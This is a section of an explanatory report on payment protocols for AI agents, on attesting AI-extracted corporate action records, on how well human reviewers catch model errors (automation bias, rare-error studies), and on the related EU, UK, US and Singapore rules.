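AP2 raises the question of how a merchant can know that a request reflects the user's true intent, without errors or "hallucinations". A mandate can show this only for the conditions the user signed. Even so, a signed spending limit enforced outside the agent could stop a transfer like Lobstar Wilde's.

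Repeated purchases need separate protection. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. A faulty agent might ignore this rule and buy the sneakers from two shops, each of which would see a valid order. The company that holds the payment details is better able to prevent this because it can record which mandates it has already accepted.

### Competing schemes and uncertain adoption

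More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, supported AP2's launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2's original roadmap began with card payments where the user was present. Version 0.2 describes the procedure for absent users in more detail and replaces the original intent and cart mandates with open and closed checkout mandates. AP2 will continue as a standard within working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless sign-in standards.

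Sixty firms support AP2, but that doesn't show that many people use it. Worldline's guide still uses the old mandate names and urges merchants to prepare for AP2, which suggests that at least some of the industry hasn't yet adopted the current version.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their messages so that merchants can distinguish them from malicious bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token to use in place of the card number. Establishing what an agent's owner wanted is harder than recognising the agent. To address this, EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, has proposed Intent Services, which would let the parties to a payment register and retrieve what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

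In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). In a PYMNTS survey, 56% of customers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

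### A wrong split with valid proofs

Suppose Company XYZ signs its announcement of a four-for-one stock split. A bank's approved model reads it on secure hardware, mistakes the three additional shares for the ratio, and writes "3" instead of "4". The bank's payment software is allowed to credit shares based on any record that passes the checks, up to a generous limit.

| Check | What it establishes | Result |
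|---|---|---|
| Company's signature | Company XYZ issued this exact text | Valid |
| Hardware report | The approved program read this text and wrote "3" | Valid |
| Signature on the record | Nobody changed the "3" afterwards | Valid |
| Signed payment authority | The credit follows the record and is within the limit | Valid |

A client who should have 4,000 shares is missing 1,000 of them, worth $100,000, even though every result in the table is correct. Replacing the hardware report with a proof of inference would make the "3" harder to forge but no more accurate. An attestor's signature would prove that the attestor approved the record, not that anyone read the announcement carefully.

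The bank can add a check on a record's meaning to the program that the hardware attests. For example, the program could sign a record only if the ratio fits the number of additional shares. The hardware report would then show that the record had passed this check. This is an improvement, but the protection comes from the check, which the bank has to think of first.

### The case for attestation

Attestation makes it easier to find the cause of an error. Without it, a bank that discovers the wrong ratio has to consider a forged announcement, an unapproved model, a changed record and a misreading. If the checks in the table are valid and the keys and hardware are sound, only the misreading is left. The bank can then look for other announcements with similar wording before they cause more wrong credits.

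Attestation also keeps the bank's accuracy tests relevant. Suppose the approved model misreads 1% of announcements, and a supplier quietly replaces it with a cheaper one that misreads 5%. Over 1,000 events, the bank would have 50 errors instead of the expected ten. A proof of which model ran would expose the substitution on the first event, even if the replacement read that announcement correctly.

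Attestation makes tampering harder because an attacker has to obtain a key or defeat the hardware instead of just editing a file. This makes the keys and the machines that use them more valuable targets. The protection is only as good as the security around the signer, and that security failed at Ostium.

In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues that people can't safely delegate payments to agents without verifiable human authorisation and limits. His organisation develops such standards, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound for disputes over permission. If a customer denies ordering a pair of sneakers, the signed limits and receipts are much better evidence than the agent's account of the conversation.

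Evidence of who did what doesn't determine who pays. AP2's specification doesn't cover how disputes are handled. In the split example, the proofs would clear the company and show that the model's operator produced the wrong ratio. But the bank could recover its $100,000 from the operator only if their contract or the law made the operator liable for misreadings.

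## How well people catch machine errors, and what regulators require

The value of an attestor's signature on a corporate action record depends on how well the attestor spots mistakes. Chainlink hasn't published how many errors its attestors caught, but researchers have tested people on similar work. They caught most copying errors but missed most errors of interpretation. On difficult items, seeing the machine's answer often led them to accept it when it was wrong.

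### Checking numbers from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a bank's review of extracted data. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform and showed each person ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a proposed figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

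Participants made the right decision about two thirds of the time. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Error in the proposed figure | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| Confused digits or a similar slip | 82% |
| A number from the wrong row or column | 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions printed on the screen | 31% |

The participants weren't finance staff and earned £1.95 for the task, so an experienced attestor would probably do better. The ranking is more informative than the percentages. If a model mistakes the three additional shares in a four-for-one split for the ratio, the error falls somewhere between the last two rows, because the number appears in the announcement but the reviewer has to know what it means. Out of 100 such mistakes, reviewers would miss 23 at a 77% catch rate and 69 at a 31% catch rate.

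Half the participants had to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half and let more wrong ones pass, which suggests that the extra work discouraged them. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group flag errors and another correct them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, although it was only 75 pence.

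Reviewers can also reject figures that are right. In one table, participants needed to know two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity to confirm a correct figure, and they handled it properly only 21% of the time. When errors are rare, false alarms like this can do more damage than missed errors. Suppose 10 of 10,000 records are wrong. Reviewers who fix eight of them but wrongly change 1% of the correct ones add about 100 errors. A reviewer should therefore be able to hold a record but not overwrite it alone.

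### Seeing the machine's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives several causes. People may overlook signs of an error, believe that the system's judgement is better than their own, or take a mental shortcut to save effort.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how much the suggestions influenced people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, made that comparison for claims on which a model's confidence was low. Some ways of presenting the model's verdict helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so overall these people did no better than those without assistance. People did better when they saw only the evidence the model had found. This evidence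 raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so its low confidence was a useful warning. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions it got right, but didn't help them meaningfully on the other 76. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern. For a stock split, a bank could follow this design by asking the reviewer how many shares a holder of 100 will own afterwards. A reviewer who works out 400 from the announcement will notice that a record with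 a ratio of three is wrong.

Making people decide first doesn't remove automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified something, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for participants from the US Military Academy at West Point. These figures don't include errors that people miss because a system gives no warning, which is what usually happens when several models agree on a wrong ratio.

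Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Results from online workers may therefore overstate the problem for a trained corporate actions clerk. But the three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment were also doing their normal jobs, and they missed the error.

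### Why people miss rare errors

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, more than half of the scored figures were wrong. In a working settlement system the share might be one in 1,000, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, and they gave up on each bag sooner when targets were rare.

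The percentages may not apply to reading dividend announcements, which is a different task from searching suitcases. But a clerk who has just approved 999 correct records has a similar reason to spend less time on the next one.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how believing errors are rare affects checking. Its reviewers appear to have been language models, so the results only suggest how people might behave. When reviewers were told that 3% of drafts contained an error, but the true rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in nine. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it.

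This suggests making the source easy to check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. A bank could display the full announcement beside the record, so that the reviewer doesn't have to open another system. It shouldn't display only the sentence the model used, because the model may have chosen the wrong one.

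A bank could also mix false records into the queue, as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. Reviewers would then see errors more often, and the bank would learn what share they catch. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, presumably because real mistakes are often subtler. The bank would also need a reliable way to block the test records from settlement.

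### Four ways to organise review

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for a human overseer: approving each decision, stepping in on exceptions, or setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Banks have two common ways to approve each decision, so there are four designs to compare.

The cheapest way to examine every record is to have a person approve a form the model has filled in. Participants in the emissions experiment averaged 48 seconds per figure on the scored tables. Approving a prefilled form is also the design most exposed to automation bias, because the reviewer sees the proposed answer first.

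In independent extraction, a person reads the announcement and fills in the fields before seeing the model's version. Software compares the two, and a third person settles any differences. Suppose a model misreads 1% of 10,000 records and a person misreads 2%. If their errors were unrelated, both would misread only about two records, but an ambiguous sentence can mislead both. If such sentences account for a tenth of the model's 100 errors, about 12 errors go undetected and the third person has about 290 differences to settle. That is far fewer undetected errors than the 23 to 69 that would remain after approval at the catch rates above, but the bank has to pay for a full manual reading of every announcement.

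Researchers have used this design to collect results from scientific papers. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted all the data first, GPT-4 compared their entries with the papers, and a person resolved any disagreements. A model can be useful for checking people's work because people make mistakes too. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) re-examined 100 data points that had passed human quality control, using a model's output for comparison, and found that 26% of the annotations were still wrong.

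Among the designs that can still stop a payment, reviewing only escalated items saves the most labour. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), a model checked about 7,000 fields from 200 applications, and on average 76% of its checks needed no human intervention. But the researchers counted a check as needing no intervention if it was correct or obviously wrong, which they could judge only because they knew the right answers. The result therefore doesn't show that software could have picked out the 76% in advance.

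Escalation also depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and the models in Kota's prediction market test sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The items that reach a reviewer are the hardest, and the model's answer is most likely to mislead on those. The two studies of low-confidence items suggest showing the reviewer the announcement and the reason for the escalation, but withholding the model's answer until the reviewer has given their own.

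### What random samples can and can't do

The fourth design is to check a random sample of records. If a proportion *p* of records is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* checks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one record in 1,000 is wrong, checking a sample of 3,000 gives a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one error. Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate sample size needed for that chance. Both calculations assume that the checker recognises every error in the sample. If checkers catch only 77% of errors, the bank needs about 3,900 records for the same chance, and if they catch 31% it needs about 9,700.

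Sampling can also provide evidence that the error rate is low. If careful checkers find no errors in 3,000 records, the bank can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. If they find none in 300, it can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. A much smaller sample can reveal a large increase. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 59 records would have a 95% chance of containing an error.

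But sampling seldom stops a particular wrong payment. Suppose a bank processes 100,000 records a year, 100 of them wrong, and checks 3,000 before they take effect. On average, the sample contains three of the wrong records, and the other 97 go through. The bank would have to check half the records to have an even chance of stopping any given error.

A better plan is for the bank to check every record that would move more than a set amount of money, plus a random sample of the rest. The bank then reviews its largest possible losses and still learns how accurate the model is on ordinary records. The limit should apply to the total a record would move across all clients, since a small dividend error can add up to a large sum over thousands of accounts.

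### The cost of checking everything

Chainlink counts more than 3.7 million corporate action announcements a year in the United States. If each has eight important fields and a reviewer spends 48 seconds on each, an announcement takes 6.4 minutes to review. Reviewing them all once would take about 395,000 hours, which is a year's work for roughly 250 people at 1,600 hours each. At an assumed $100,000 per person, that would cost about $25 million a year.

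That is little compared with the $15 billion that Barnaby Nelson thinks a golden copy of the data could save. The cost of human review is a weak reason to skip it for a record that the whole industry shares. Independent extraction might take twice as long, but it would still be affordable.

A bank that makes a million payments a day would need more than 1,600 people working eight-hour days to spend 48 seconds reviewing each one.

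Volume also varies. If three times the usual number of announcements arrive in a week and the staff stays the same, the time for each falls from 6.4 minutes to about two. Evidence on how time affects reviewers' decisions is mixed. Beck and colleagues found almost no direct correlation between time and accuracy, but after they controlled for other differences between people, those who spent longer were more accurate. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied more on an initial suggestion when they had less time to decide.

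*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can use up scarce time, become "ceremonial", or strengthen a reviewer's attachment to a mistaken view. A well-designed automatic block can do better than a rushed review. Suppose a model misreads the ratio in 100 stock-split records, and 70 of the announcements also give the number of additional shares. A rule that compares the two numbers catches all 70 errors if the model extracts the second number correctly. Hurried reviewers with a 31% catch rate would stop only 31. Banks that receive the record may also drop their own checks because a reviewer has approved it, so a poor review can leave the whole chain with less protection than no review.

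The argument is weaker for errors that nobody foresaw. A person might notice that an announcement looks forged or that the company already split its shares last month, but a rule can catch these problems only if somebody has written one for them. Automatic blocks and human reviewers therefore work best together if the blocks shorten the queue enough to give reviewers time to check each case carefully.

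### The EU AI Act and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives one financial example, the assessment of a person's creditworthiness. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include software that reads a dividend announcement. It does include safety components of "critical digital infrastructure", but the Act ties this phrase to an EU category for services such as data centres and cloud computing, and financial market infrastructure is a separate category.

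An amending law postponed the oversight duty for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). As of December 2026, the AI Act therefore doesn't require anyone to review a model's record before settlement. It still won't when the duty starts, unless the same system also performs a high-risk task.

The duty is modest even where it applies. Under Article 14, a provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, but a reviewer who is aware of it can still miss the one wrong record in 1,000. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are likely to have others.

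The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is also binding. Article 22 restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If a firm relies on the exception for contracts, the individual can ask for a person to intervene. Article 22 might help someone whose collateral a program has sold, but it probably doesn't cover the routine crediting of shares, and it doesn't protect companies. Individuals usually ask for intervention after the decision, when the money may already have moved.

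The UK has loosened its version of this restriction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most fully automated decisions about individuals if the firm offers safeguards such as human intervention on request. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Those include a binding regime that makes named senior managers responsible for their part of a firm, including its use of software.

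### Finality and operational risk

The main international standard for payment systems, depositories and clearing houses is the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which central banks and securities regulators published in 2012. Under Principle 8, operators should provide clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day it is due, and sooner where necessary. They should also define the point after which a participant can't revoke an instruction. Principle 17 covers operational risk, including faulty systems and human error. Under it, operators should identify and control likely sources of failure, and plan to resume critical systems within two hours of a disruption.

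Neither Principle 8 nor Principle 17 requires a person to review each instruction. A system can resume within two hours and settle every transfer on time while using the wrong split ratio. Principle 8 makes checks before finality more important, but the best argument under these principles for reviewing a model's output comes from Principle 17, because a model misreading its input is now an obvious source of failure.

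The principles aren't themselves law, but national authorities have written them into binding rules. In the United States, SEC Rule 17ad-22 requires major clearing agencies, including DTCC's depository, to define when settlement is final and to manage operational risk. SEC Rule 15c3-5, on market access, requires automatic limits on orders. Neither rule requires a person to check every item.

### Guidance on AI and agents

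Singapore has gone furthest in writing expectations for AI across its financial sector. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), its central bank and financial regulator, issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on controls over a system's life cycle (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

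These are supervisory expectations, so breaking one isn't an offence in itself, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses a firm. The November 2025 draft was closer to the experimental evidence than the AI Act is. Under the draft, human oversight should account for decision fatigue as well as automation bias, and should include documented interventions, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. A record of interventions would let a bank see that a reviewer had approved 5,000 records in a row, but the bank would need planted errors or a second check to learn whether the reviewer had missed any mistakes.

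MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need on AI agents. It has also published a white paper, SAFR, which proposes how to authorise an agent's actions, when to bring in a person and what to record at each decision, as Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* explains. In one use that firms have tried, agents make routine payments within preset limits. People review the limits and the exceptions, but most payments go out without human review.

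MAS is more cautious about consumers. In November 2026 its chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned people not to give AI agents the login details for their financial accounts because safeguards were still too weak. Goh (2026) reports in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol that banks can use to check an agent's identity and authority.

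American guidance on AI agents is less detailed. FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 warned brokers about agents that act without human validation and approval, and suggested that firms consider where a person should oversee them. The report creates no new legal requirements, but a broker's existing duty to supervise its business applies whether a clerk or a model prepares the record.
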